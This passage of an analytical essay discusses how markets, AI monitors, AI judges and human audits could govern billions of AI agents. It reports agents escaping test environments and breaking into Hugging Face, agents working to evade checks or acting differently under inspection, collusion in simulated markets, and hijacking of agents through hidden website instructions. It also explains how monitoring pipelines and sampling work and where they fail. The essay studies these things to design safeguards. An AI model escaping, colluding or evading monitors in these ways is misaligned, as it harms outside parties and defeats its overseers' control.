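- Two honest bidders each want one item, worth $9 to each, and the rival offers $10 for the pair. The two should win. Each would still have won by claiming a little over $1, so the auction can't charge either of them much more than $1, or they would lie.
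- One bidder who wants both items at $9 each could pose as those two. To remove the temptation, the auction must charge it no more than about $2.
- A bidder who values the items at only $4 each can then claim $9 each and win both for about $2, although the rival values them more.

Despite the theorem, Vickrey's rule withstands false names when each extra item is worth less than the last, as in the earlier example of ten computing hours. It can fail when items are worth more together, such as two hours that are useful only as a pair.

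Voting does much worse. Conitzer and Yokoo report that, with two options, the best rule that gives no agent a reason to vote twice is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin. If 100 agents want one option and one agent wants the other, each option has a 50% chance of winning. Agents with different owners therefore can't settle their rules by majority vote unless somebody checks who is voting.

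Checking every bidder's identity is expensive and intrusive. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* suggests checking only enough bids to remove the gain from using extra names. In the example, the auctioneer would need to confirm only that the two $9 bids came from different bidders. Someone must still be able to find out who is behind an agent. Comparing the software wouldn't help, since two copies of one model may legitimately work for two people. Tying each agent to a company wouldn't be quite enough, because one owner can set up several companies.

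### Sources that lie

In Anthropic's test of agents with an unreliable source, nobody warned the agent that one of its four scouts might lie. The agent had 10 to 15 decisions to notice that this scout's reports contradicted the others. Newer models scored closer to an ideal listener that drops a source once two others contradict it.

Better models help, but the test also gave them overlapping sources and repeated dealings. An agent buying a used laptop may have only the seller's description and may never deal with that seller again. False names make the problem worse. If the liar controlled two of the four scouts, those two could back each other up and contradict the honest ones, and the ideal listener's rule could lead it to drop an honest source.

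Reputation lets an agent learn from other agents' dealings. Suppose a seller with a good record earns $2 more per sale than a newcomer, and cheating a customer brings in $100 once. Cheating is then profitable unless the seller expects to make more than 50 further sales. A cheater who can start again under a new name loses only the $2 per sale, so the market has to put newcomers at a greater disadvantage, for example by requiring a deposit, which also burdens honest newcomers.

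Hadfield and Koh raise other problems with records. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent that broke a contract by accident, and long records can draw all the business to a few old agents. Agents might erase or falsify their records, and owners might sell those records, so that a dishonest agent could buy a good reputation. Unlike a human trader, an agent can have its underlying model replaced overnight by its owner, and the old model's record would then be poor evidence about the new one.

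An outside body could fill that gap by certifying a particular version of an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a certificate could cover what data an agent collects, which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval. Other agents could refuse to deal with one that lacks a certificate, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites. But a survey of 67 agents found that fewer than 20% of developers had disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported outside safety tests, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025).

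### Selling at the same moment

Copies of one model tend to react alike, and in a market this can make the price collapse. Say that each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of selling after a piece of bad news, and that any two agents' decisions have a correlation of *ρ*. The number of sellers then typically varies around its average by

√(*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

Adding agents to a market averages out their independent mistakes but not their shared ones, which grow with the population. If each of 10,000 agents has a 10% chance of selling and their decisions are uncorrelated, about 1,000 sell, give or take 30. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their decisions, the number is still about 1,000, but give or take 950. For a billion agents, the variation is about 9,500 sellers without correlation and 95 million with it.

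Prices also carry less information when this happens. Hadfield and Koh note that prices in a large market still reflect what people want if AI buyers make independent mistakes, but if the buyers have a shared bias, prices partly reflect that too.

The usual precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh think automated trading probably made the crash worse. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents, so the crash shows how fast automated markets can fall but not how likely language models are to cause such a fall. The evidence on language models comes from experiments such as Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, in which all the agents defected at the same time. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional case on a larger scale, in which backup agents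 at thousands of companies all rush to rent servers after an outage and other firms' agents mistake the rush for an attack. Every agent in this scenario does its own job properly, so testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the danger.

An attacker could also deliberately set off a shared reaction. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan gives the example of several businesses that use the same company's agent to manage their stock. Hidden instructions on one supplier's website could hijack all of their agents.

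Stock exchanges deal with panics through circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A market for agents could do the same, or make each agent wait a random time before it sells. Neither works if it is voluntary, because the agent that sells first gets the best price. Whoever runs the circuit breaker must be able to stop every owner's agents at once, and it would help them to know beforehand which agents run on the same model.

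### People outside the deal and people with weaker agents

Two agents can make a deal that suits both of their owners but harms someone else. In the break-in at Hugging Face, agents harmed a company that had no part in their task, though no market was involved. The standard remedy is liability. For example, suppose a precaution costs $20 and makes a $10,000 accident one percentage point less likely, preventing $100 of harm on average. An owner who has to pay for accidents will take the precaution, but an owner the victim can't trace won't. If the agent itself is liable but holds only $1,000, the precaution saves it only $10 on average, which is less than the $20 cost, so it won't take the precaution either.

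Liability therefore requires an identifiable party behind the agent and enough money to pay damages. Even when both exist, Hadfield and Koh see legal difficulties. Courts seldom hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal is usually liable only for acts within the agent's authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" gives the agent very wide authority and makes the results hard to foresee. As an alternative, Hadfield and Koh propose letting people sue the agent itself and seize its assets, as Hadfield had suggested earlier. The $1,000 example shows why the agent would need large assets or insurance.

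In an earlier version of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case from a model by Ely and Szentes. Machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If some machines tend to multiply faster than they should, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from the others, the fast multipliers take over. The economy ends up consisting of machines that make machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is abstract, but it shows that prices can't keep an economy working for people unless someone can tell the fast multipliers from the other machines.

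People can also lose out in deals their own agents make. In Anthropic's staff market, those with the weaker model got worse prices and hardly noticed. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that found "large disparities" in how well different agents bargain. Owners who want to do better may make their agents more stubborn. Suppose a seller would accept $40 and a buyer would pay $60, so a deal creates a gain of $20. If one owner tells its agent to insist on $15 of the gain, the agent may well get it. If both owners do this, the seller's agent won't go below $55, the buyer's won't go above $45, and the $20 is lost.

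A shopping agent's habits can be expensive for its owner too. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes Affonso's research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in shopping agents. Competition between sellers doesn't protect the customer, because each seller gains by exploiting the bias. In Microsoft's simulated market, for example, the speed of a seller's reply influenced agents' choices far more than the quality of its offer, so a platform that gave some sellers a faster connection would in effect decide which sellers made the sales.

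A market's operator can impose fixed prices and well-designed auctions, which make bargaining skill matter less. These rules don't stop the operator itself from exploiting customers, so someone outside the market must be able to test the agents and inspect how the platform treats them.

### What an accountable agent would need

Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements to traffic lights and licence plates, which make roads safer in ways that driving lessons can't. Their proposals, together with the records that Hadfield and Koh discuss, would fit together roughly as follows when a company's agent buys 50 laptops:

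1. A trusted body confirms the company's identity and links it to the agent. The seller might learn only that some real company is responsible, while a court could get the name.
2. The agent presents an ID, which leads to its certificates, including one showing that it may spend this much.
3. The seller's agent looks up the buyer's record.
4. A commitment device, such as an account that neither side controls, holds the payment until the laptops arrive.
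5. If something goes wrong, either side can report it and try to reverse the deal. If that fails, the seller can take the company to court or to an agreed arbitrator.

Each part has weaknesses. Someone can strip identifying data from an agent's messages. An ID is useful only where others recognise it, and a central file of who owns which agent would tempt thieves and governments that want to watch people. Sellers who want to keep prices high could use a commitment device to enforce a price floor. AI Frontiers lists as open questions whether an agent's contracts bind its user, and how courts would divide liability among users, developers and the companies in between.

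### Governments or private bodies

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues that companies will build most of this themselves. People are more likely to use agents that they can control and that others trust, so developers have good reason to provide spending limits, undo functions, reputation systems and shared protocols. The only gap he identifies that clearly requires government action now is the lack of a way for agents to prove that an official ID is genuine. For the other gaps, he wants governments to monitor private systems and step in if they turn out to be insecure, unfair or incompatible.

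He makes a partial exception for risks to the whole system, because customers don't choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. American regulators standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash. Schneier on Security goes further and says governments should prevent such risks. They could require companies to test their agents together or promote a universal ID. SIPRI, a peace research institute, wants international rules. It observed in 2025 that no framework required or even enabled AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents.

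Hadfield and Koh leave the choice open. They note that merchants' private clubs and records supported a great expansion of trade before modern regulation existed. But those clubs worked by excluding cheats, which is harder when a cheat can return under a new identity.

Chan's reasoning about incentives seems right, and it leads to different answers for different failures:

| Failure | Rule | Power it requires | Private incentive to supply it |
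|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Tests before and during use, limits on shared data | Inspecting sellers' agents and forbidding some of them | Weak: sellers profit from high prices |
| False names | Identity checks | Finding out who is behind an agent | Strong for platforms, but they need official records |
| Lies | Records, certificates, deposits | Excluding cheats | Strong |
| Simultaneous selling | Circuit breakers, joint tests | Stopping all owners' agents | Moderate within one exchange, weak across several |
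| Harm to outsiders | Liability, insurance | Seizing assets | Weak: the victims aren't customers |
| Unequal bargaining | Fixed prices, tests for bias | Inspecting platforms | Mixed: some platforms profit from the bias |

Private bodies can do a lot where the people a rule burdens also benefit from it. Collusion and harm to outsiders are the clearest cases for government, because the victims aren't part of the arrangement and can't protect themselves by refusing to join it.

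### How much of the problem the rules take over

An enforcer of market rules has to know who owns which agent, which agents run on the same model and whether a seller's record is true. That is much less than a central planner has to know, since the enforcer doesn't need to know what an hour of computing is worth to anyone. But prices don't reveal these facts, and owners often have reasons to hide them, just as they would hide from a planner the most they would pay. Markets therefore leave part of the coordination problem for their rules to solve.

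This evidence supports step four, that markets can do part of the directing under enforced rules, fairly well. The support is strongest for false names, where a theorem rules out a perfect auction without identity checks. It is reasonably good for collusion in markets with few sellers and weaker for lies, which newer models are better at spotting. All of it applies mainly to agents with different owners, because a single company already knows which agents are its own and can stop them all.

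The need for these rules is not enough to show that AI should run them. Courts, registers and merger reviews can work at the pace of human officials, at least while disputes are few, but a circuit breaker must act faster, because the 2010 flash crash was over in 15 minutes.

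## Whether the governing would have to be done by AI

A rule that must be enforced within seconds doesn't necessarily need an AI system, because a circuit breaker can be a few lines of ordinary software. The case for AI enforcers (step five) also depends on the volume of agent activity and on rules that take judgement to apply. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that manual checks and periodic reviews can't keep pace with agents, and that enforcement has to become continuous and technology-driven.

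### How many people it would take

Suppose a billion agents each take 100 actions a day, and a monitor flags one action in 10,000 for a person to judge. That makes 10 million cases a day. If a reviewer can judge 50 cases a day, the work needs 200,000 people. In general,

reviewers = (agents × actions per agent per day × share flagged) ÷ cases per reviewer per day

Hiring 200,000 people would be expensive but possible. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost $10 billion a year, or $10 per agent. Finding the cases would take far more people. A person who spent ten seconds on each action could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so checking all 100 billion would take about 35 million people and cost more than $1,700 a year per agent. On these assumptions, there are too many actions for people to check, but people could still judge the cases a machine detects.

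| Change to the assumptions | Cases a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Only 10 million agents need outside oversight | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 actions per agent per day | 100 million | 2 million |
| One action in 47,000 flagged | 2.1 million | 43,000 |
| 1,000 actions, one in 47,000 flagged | 21 million | 430,000 |
| Five cases per reviewer per day | 10 million | 2 million |
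| A second AI system passes on one flag in 2,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

A hundred actions a day per agent is probably too low. If the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor analysed in August 2026 all came from the 30,000 or so agents on its main platform, each agent made about 1,100 a day. But the monitor blocked only one decision in 47,000, and using both figures roughly doubles the original estimate.

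OpenAI's experience suggests a lower number. It ran a monitor on tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 of them triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered the most serious alert. If a billion agents each completed one such session a day, that rate would produce at most 100,000 cases a day, enough work for 2,000 reviewers. However, the agents that later broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not writing code for staff, so the low rate in coding sessions is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

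The flag rate is also partly a choice, because a more sensitive monitor misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. Suppose one action in a million breaks a rule, and the monitor catches 99% of those but also flags one innocent action in 10,000. It then raises 99,000 true alarms a day and about 10 million false ones. Only about 1% of the cases that reach reviewers are real, so a reviewer who judges 50 a day sees a real one about every two days and is likely to become careless.

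A second AI system can greatly reduce the number of cases people have to review. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 194,000 cases remain, nearly half of them real, and 3,900 people can handle them. The two systems together miss almost 6,000 breaches a day. The calculation assumes that the second system doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic if both run on similar models.

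### What waiting costs

Speed is a separate problem from volume. A simple partial solution is for a machine to freeze an agent immediately and leave the decision to a person, but innocent agents would also lose time while frozen.

With the original numbers, an agent gets flagged about once every 100 days. If a person then takes a day to decide, the agent is idle for one day in 101. If a decision takes 30 days, as it easily could in a court, the agent is idle for 30 days in every 130, or 23% of the time. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day gets flagged every ten days, and a 30-day wait would keep it idle 75% of the time.

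People can decide what to do about a frozen agent if they decide within hours, or if only a few kinds of action lead to a freeze. Freezing the agent is useless when the delay itself does the damage, for example when a hospital's agent is ordering blood. An AI system will often have to make those decisions, because they must be made immediately.

### Four jobs of governing

Governing a population of agents involves at least four jobs, and the amount of work in each grows in a different way:

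1. Detecting breaches. The work grows with the number of actions.
2. Applying the rules and settling disputes. The work grows with the number of suspicious actions and quarrels.
3. Writing the rules. One rule can cover every agent, so the work grows with the variety of situations.
4. Choosing the goals that the rules serve, such as whether low prices matter more than equal treatment. More agents don't add to this work unless they raise new questions.

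Writing a limit of one request a minute takes no longer for a billion agents than for ten. The argument from volume therefore supports giving AI detection and much of the work of applying rules, but not the other two jobs.

Anyone who thinks AI must also write the rules needs a different argument. They could argue that legislatures are too slow to close loopholes, since they take months to respond and a million copies of a model may soon use a loophole that one copy discovers. But officials could impose a temporary ban the same day and leave the permanent rule to the legislature. A more serious argument is that the rules may become too technical for people to write, though legislators already rely on experts for technical law and still decide what the law is for.

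Applying rules can also turn into writing them. Suppose a rule forbids "unfair" offers, and an AI system decides 10 million cases a day, but people see only 5,000 of them. Agents will learn what the system lets through, and that becomes the rule in practice. Almeida and colleagues make a related argument that algorithms are institutions and not just tools, because they structure how people interact and influence who gets what.

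People can limit this drift without reading every case. If the AI judge is wrong about 2% of the time, a random sample of about 3,000 decisions is enough to measure the error rate to within half a percentage point. Sixty reviewers could read that many in a day, and the sample would not need to be larger if the AI judge decided 10 billion cases instead of 10 million. The sample has to be random because, if people see only the cases that the AI judge passes on to them, they will never see the ones it decides confidently but wrongly.

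### AI monitors

Detection is the most developed of the four jobs. After its agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, OpenAI described a larger monitoring system, which works in stages according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*:

1. Small programs called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity that they pass.
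2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. An investigating agent works out what happened. It can read the agent's other transcripts and run code in isolation to test the evidence.
4. If the evidence suggests that somebody may need to intervene, the system alerts people.

OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and its own use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer without using the probes first. It has separate agents for investigating alignment and security, and the security agents look for escapes and break-ins.

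The 5% sample guards against breaches that the probes can't recognise. A single breach has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, but if agents repeat the same trick 100 times, there is a more than 99% chance that the reviewer will see it at least once. Sampling is therefore better at revealing repeated breaches than at stopping a single disaster. At 100 billion actions a day, the sample would contain 5 billion, so a machine would have to review it first.

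BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two tests of the system. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents had escaped, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured address system. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

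The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew what had happened at Hugging Face when it ran the replay, and recorded agents can't react to being watched. In both cases, AI detected the problem and people still had time to decide what to do. That division of labour suits a break-in that takes a day, but it would have been too slow for the flash crash of 2010, which would have ended before anyone had read the alert.

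Detecting problems after the event also depends on AI. According to Inc. Russia, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators of the July incident, told reporters that nobody could have worked through so much data without AI. The same article describes Watcher, a product from the safety company Apollo Research that checks a coding agent's actions before it takes them. A quick filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person.

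All of these monitors look at particular agents, so they could miss harm that no single agent causes. Baronchelli and his colleagues had groups of language-model agents play a game in which each agent earned a reward for choosing the same name as its partner. The groups settled on shared names, and a group could develop a strong preference for one name even when none of its agents, inspected individually, showed that preference.

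That makes monitoring harder but doesn't add much to the volume. An official needs averages, not transcripts, to notice that prices are drifting upwards across a whole market. A few economists with good data might detect such a drift better than a billion checks of single actions would.

### AI judges

OpenAI also uses AI to apply rules. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and it used to ask the user before doing anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that makes those decisions instead. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent refused seven of the other 720 and approved the rest. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the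 other three it stopped and asked the user.

If each agent takes 100 actions a day, a user would get about seven questions a day from each agent under the old arrangement and one a month under the new one. Somebody running 50 agents could hardly answer 360 questions a day but could easily answer one or two.

A billion agents would still produce 30 million questions a day, enough to occupy 600,000 reviewers in a central office. But these questions go to the agents' own users, who know what they wanted. If each user had ten agents, they would get a question every three or four days. The calculation of 200,000 reviewers leaves out these users, who can do much of the judging themselves if they have a reason to care about the answer.

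Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewing agent did well on tests of dangerous actions, and that most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI now relies on it. The agent approves about 99% of requests, but that rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the requests are harmless or the agent is lenient.

Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for a whole economy of agents, with three tiers. AI overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce simple rules automatically and flag signs of fraud or wider danger. Automated adjudicators would take the flagged cases and could freeze an account or transaction while they gathered evidence. Human experts would decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases. The system would depend on records that nobody can alter and that both people and AI systems can read.

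The proposal appears again among the paper's recommendations, but there the middle tier is reduced to automatic containment, and people review the hard cases directly. An AI system that only freezes things leaves the judgement to people, who have to make it quickly enough. If the system could also close cases, it would be the only judge that most agents and their owners ever dealt with.

Neither OpenAI's reviewer nor Cursor's conflict-settling agent has to settle disputes between different owners. The volume argument shows that somebody will want cheap judges for disputes between different companies' agents, but the losing side may not accept the verdict.

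### AI that designs rules

Researchers had AI systems writing rules before language-model agents existed. In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce built the AI Economist, a simulation in which a few workers with different skills gathered materials, traded and built houses. A separate AI planner set the income tax. The workers learned to earn more under the current tax, while the planner learned which tax best combined equality and productivity. By that measure, the planner's tax did 16% better than a standard formula from tax economics, even though the workers learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between periods.

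DeepMind's "Democratic AI", which Raphael Koster and colleagues published in 2022, used real people. They played an investment game in groups, starting with unequal amounts of money. Each player chose how much to put into a common fund, the fund grew, and a rule determined how to share it out. The researchers built the AI's rule in steps:

1. They recorded how people played and voted under various rules.
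2. They trained simulated players to behave in the same way.
3. They trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players.
4. They let new groups of people play under the AI's rule and under rules that humans had designed, then vote.

The AI's rule won the majority vote. The rule compensated for some of the initial inequality and gave little to players who contributed only a small share of what they had.

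In both projects, people chose the goal. Zheng and colleagues designed their planner to balance equality against productivity, and Koster and colleagues designed theirs to win votes. A planner with another goal would have produced a different tax. The experiments show that AI can do the third job, at least in a small, closed world, but they don't show that AI has to do it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing agent economies on limited public tasks, such as running a university's energy grid or sharing water in a farming district. That would be a much harder test for an AI-designed rule, because users could find loopholes that the simulation left out.

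Work on language-model agents has focused more on whether they obey rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had agents repeatedly choose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions, then decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Some models kept cooperation high throughout, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did surprisingly badly. An institution that works for one model may therefore fail for another, which is a problem for rules that must cover agents from many providers.

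*Institutional AI* reports a direct test of enforcement. Language models ran competing firms in a simulated market under three arrangements, with 90 runs of each. Without rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a ban to the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. In the third arrangement, a public file listed what was allowed and the penalty for each breach, and software looked for signs of coordination and applied the penalties. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

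That result supports automated enforcement, since the written ban failed without it. It also shows that people can write the file and choose the goal while a machine does the rest.

### Ways to need less AI government

Going by the formula for reviewers, the simplest alternative is to have fewer agents or slower ones. If every agent could take only ten actions a day, 20,000 reviewers would be enough. But this would save only $9 a year per agent, and an owner whose agent did a tenth of its work would lose far more than that unless the work was almost worthless. Slowing all agents down therefore makes sense only if it prevents serious damage.

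Delaying only the dangerous actions would slow work less. Large payments, the release of new software and the creation of further agents could all require a waiting period, while ordinary work went on at full speed. In OpenAI's sample, only about 7% of actions went outside the sandbox. But a company that delays its agents will lose business to one that doesn't, as in Bariach and Law's story of the fishing boats. Everyone would need to follow the same delays, so somebody would have to enforce them, though ordinary software can count and time actions without AI.

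Fixed limits in software can prevent some failures. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that set prices based on each other's, which pushed the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. A cap on weekly price increases would have prevented this. Rate limits, such as the cap on requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, are predictable and take little computation, but an owner can get around them by registering more agents, and they also hold back the occasional agent that has a good reason to hurry.

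A sandbox is also a fixed rule, and it was enough to govern most of the actions in OpenAI's sample, since 93% of them needed no judge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes for research models among the company's main safeguards. Simon Willison says he would rather rely on detailed network logs and traditional analysis than on AI monitors. Inc. Russia also quotes Avery Pennarun, who runs the network company Tailscale, as saying that controlling agents' access to a network involves nothing fundamentally new.

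They are right that much of the work doesn't need AI, but fixed limits have drawbacks. Trębacz and colleagues found that users switched to a mode with no limits when the sandbox interrupted them too often. Sandboxes can also have holes, and in September the AI monitor noticed one. No fixed rule can express a ban on deceiving customers, because deciding whether a message is deceptive requires understanding what it means.

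Liability would leave owners to restrain their agents, so public officials would see only the cases that led to a claim. If one flagged action in 1,000 did so, a billion agents would produce 10,000 claims a day instead of 10 million cases. Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable body, much as the law treats a company, so that liability also covers harm the agents cause together. Apart from the problem of owners who can't be traced or can't pay, the main drawback is that liability acts only after the damage is done.

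Liability would also reduce AI's role less than it seems. An owner with 10,000 agents can't watch them in person any more than a regulator can, so it would buy an AI monitor. Y Combinator alone has funded 106 companies that monitor agents. AI would still do the detecting, but it would work for the owners, and different owners could choose different monitors.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, would replace much regulation with bargaining. In an example from his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, residents' agents set a price for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and a delivery truck's agent decides whether to pay it. If the price is $3, the truck takes a detour if that costs $2, but pays if the detour costs $5. No official has to know about the asthma or the delivery, which applies Hayek's argument to rules.

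Before this kind of bargaining can start, somebody must decide whether residents can charge for clean air or truck owners can charge for staying away. Krier also proposes institutions to deal with people who demand absurd prices. Homeowners could each enter the lowest payment they would accept for a new building nearby, and software would combine these into one offer to the developer. People who claim a very high value for their property would have to pay tax on that value. On questions of community values, he would give each person an equal vote instead of letting the highest payer win.

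Even if these institutions are voluntary, something has to apply their rules. If a billion agents each made 100 small deals a day and disputed one in 10,000, there would be 10 million disputes a day, the same number as before. Krier expects automatic escrow accounts and reputation systems to settle nearly all of them immediately. If he is right, his proposal would mean that fewer rules are written from the top and that machines do even more of the work of applying rules.

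With a billion agents, detection would still need AI under any of the alternatives, so step five is very likely true for detection. Sandboxes, limits, waiting periods and liability could together reduce judging to an amount people could handle, with a moderate loss of speed. Whether step five is true for judging therefore depends on how much delay people will accept. The argument gives no reason to believe it for rules and goals.

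### One governor or several

If AI systems do much of the enforcing, they could belong to one authority or to several. Bariach and Law compare agents' present situation to the "state of nature" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where people live in constant strife because no common power keeps order. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to give up some freedom to a sovereign, and it did not depend on making them better people first.

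A single governing system for all agents could detect the same trick spreading across several platforms, apply the same rule to everyone and stop a panic in every market simultaneously. Owners couldn't move their agents to whichever platform had the weakest rules. But the system's mistakes would also affect every agent at once, and nobody could correct it. If it wrongly froze one honest action in 10,000, there would be no other governing system to show that a better monitor was possible.

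Baronchelli expects several sovereigns instead, one for each platform. He considers this worse than separating the powers, and takes markets as his model. On a stock market, for example, the exchange runs trading and can halt it, a regulator investigates, courts decide cases and a legislature writes the law.

His test is whether someone who is harmed can get redress. Suppose a freelance translator finds that clients' agents on four platforms all offer her 30% less than they did a year ago. The agents reached the lower rate by adjusting to one another's offers. They never discussed it, and no client asked for it.

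If each of the four platforms is sovereign, each can show that its agents kept to its rules, and her complaint fails. A single governor could look at all four platforms and change the outcome, but if its bargaining rules had caused the fall, she would be asking it to judge itself. With separate powers, an investigator could demand records from all four platforms, a court that no platform ran could order a remedy, and a legislature could change the rule for everyone.

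The record of platforms with human users gives little reason to rely on platforms alone. In *The Networked Leviathan*, the legal scholar Paul Gowder argues that companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon have failed to stop fraud, misinformation and violence among their users. He blames the complexity of what they have to govern and the companies' incentives. AI monitors might help with the complexity, but a platform that earns more when agents make bad deals would still have little reason to prevent those deals.

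AI companies currently do all four jobs for their own agents. OpenAI's security investigators and its alignment investigators are separate systems, but both work for OpenAI, which also writes the rules and chooses the goals. The closest thing to a separate power is a plan by Anthropic and OpenAI to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, but the companies set the terms, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If the evaluators can report problems but can't order anyone to fix them, they have only part of a regulator's power.

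Hobbes would have objected that divided powers destroy one another, since nobody can settle a quarrel between the court and the legislature. Many countries have lived with that problem for centuries, but their institutions usually have months to work out who is right, and AI institutions might not. The monitor, the judge and the appeal judge would also be separate only in name if they all ran on one model, because they would share its blind spots. In the Hanabi experiment, three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were worth only 1.1 independent observers.

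Separation also has to allow for emergencies. A platform can't wait for a court before it freezes an agent that is emptying bank accounts. It could be allowed to freeze an agent for one day, after which the freeze would end unless a body outside the platform had confirmed it. No platform could then keep a competitor's agent frozen for more than a day on its own authority. At the original flag rate, an honest agent would lose about one working day in a hundred.

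## What human control would consist of

If AI systems detected breaches and judged most cases, people could still instruct their own agents, review particular actions, set rules and budgets, and replace or stop the governing systems. People can have one of these kinds of control without the others, because each depends on different information and a different power. An opinion article in Social Europe describes control as the capacity to understand, intervene and change direction, which requires more than a kill switch.

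| Kind of control | Information it needs | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing agents | What the principal wants, and what an agent might do to get it | Agents that obey |
| Reviewing actions | Complete records, and the expertise to recognise a breach | Blocking or reversing an action in time |
| Setting rules and budgets | How the whole population behaves, and who gains or loses | Authority over every owner, and systems that apply the rules as written |
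| Replacing or stopping a governing system | Evidence of failure that doesn't come from the system itself | Control of the computers, and a substitute that is ready to run |

A principal can instruct only its own agents. In the example of the translator whose rates fell by 30%, any client could have told its agent to pay the old rate. But that client would have paid more than its competitors, and the going rate would hardly have changed.

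Budgets are a cruder form of control, but they apply more widely. A cap on computing time works even if nobody understands what the agents are doing, since an agent can't run without chips. Rules can be more precise, but the people who write them have to know what is going wrong and what the alternatives are, and they will probably get much of that information from AI systems. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, calls the resulting danger "agenda control". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he explains that an AI system doesn't need a vote if it selects the options that people vote on, because people don't notice the absence of options they never saw. A legislature could guard against this by getting proposals from several systems and from people who don't use them.

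People's power to replace a governing system depends on how much it would cost to go without one during the switch. Suppose a system screens every payment that agents make, and stopping it would halt $5 billion of business a day. If a replacement takes 30 days to install, switching costs $150 billion, and officials would tolerate very bad government before paying that. If a standby system can take over within an hour, switching costs no more than about $200 million. Officials have the same legal right to switch in both cases, but they would use it far more readily in the second. A standby that regularly judged a small share of real cases would also show people where the two systems disagree.

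### Auditing by sample

People can't read every action, but they can check a random sample. If a share *p* of actions breaks a rule and reviewers check *n* of them, the chance of seeing at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a breach rate of 0.1%, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding one, whatever the size of the population.

Finding no breaches in a sample does not rule out a large number of them. If reviewers check 3,000 actions and find no breaches, they can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 0.1%. But a billion agents that each take 100 actions a day could still commit almost 100 million breaches a day.

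An average can also hide one bad owner. Suppose an owner has 10,000 of the billion agents, and one in ten of those agents' actions breaks a rule. That is one action in a million across the population, and 3,000 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. Thirty checks on that owner's agents would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If every owner had 10,000 agents, 2,000 reviewers could check each owner this way once a month, provided they knew who owned which agents.

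Three things can break the calculation even when the sample is perfectly random:

- **Reviewers may not recognise a breach.** If they recognise only a tenth of the breaches they look at, the chance of finding one in 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 26%. Ten times as many checks would restore it. But if they can't recognise a kind of breach at all, such as a subtle flaw in a design that no person understands, no number of checks will help.
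- **Agents may behave differently under inspection.** Suppose agents break a rule in 0.1% of ordinary actions but in only 0.001% of actions that they believe someone is checking. An announced test of 3,000 actions then has a 3% chance of finding a breach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to get round a check that probably didn't exist, so agents do sometimes adapt to what they believe about inspection. Reviewers learn more from ordinary records that they pick out afterwards.
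- **A single rare breach may do most of the harm.** A $10 breach in every 1,000 actions costs a cent per action on average. A $10 billion breach in every 10 billion actions costs a dollar per action, a hundred times as much, yet 3,000 checks have about a one in 3 million chance of including one.

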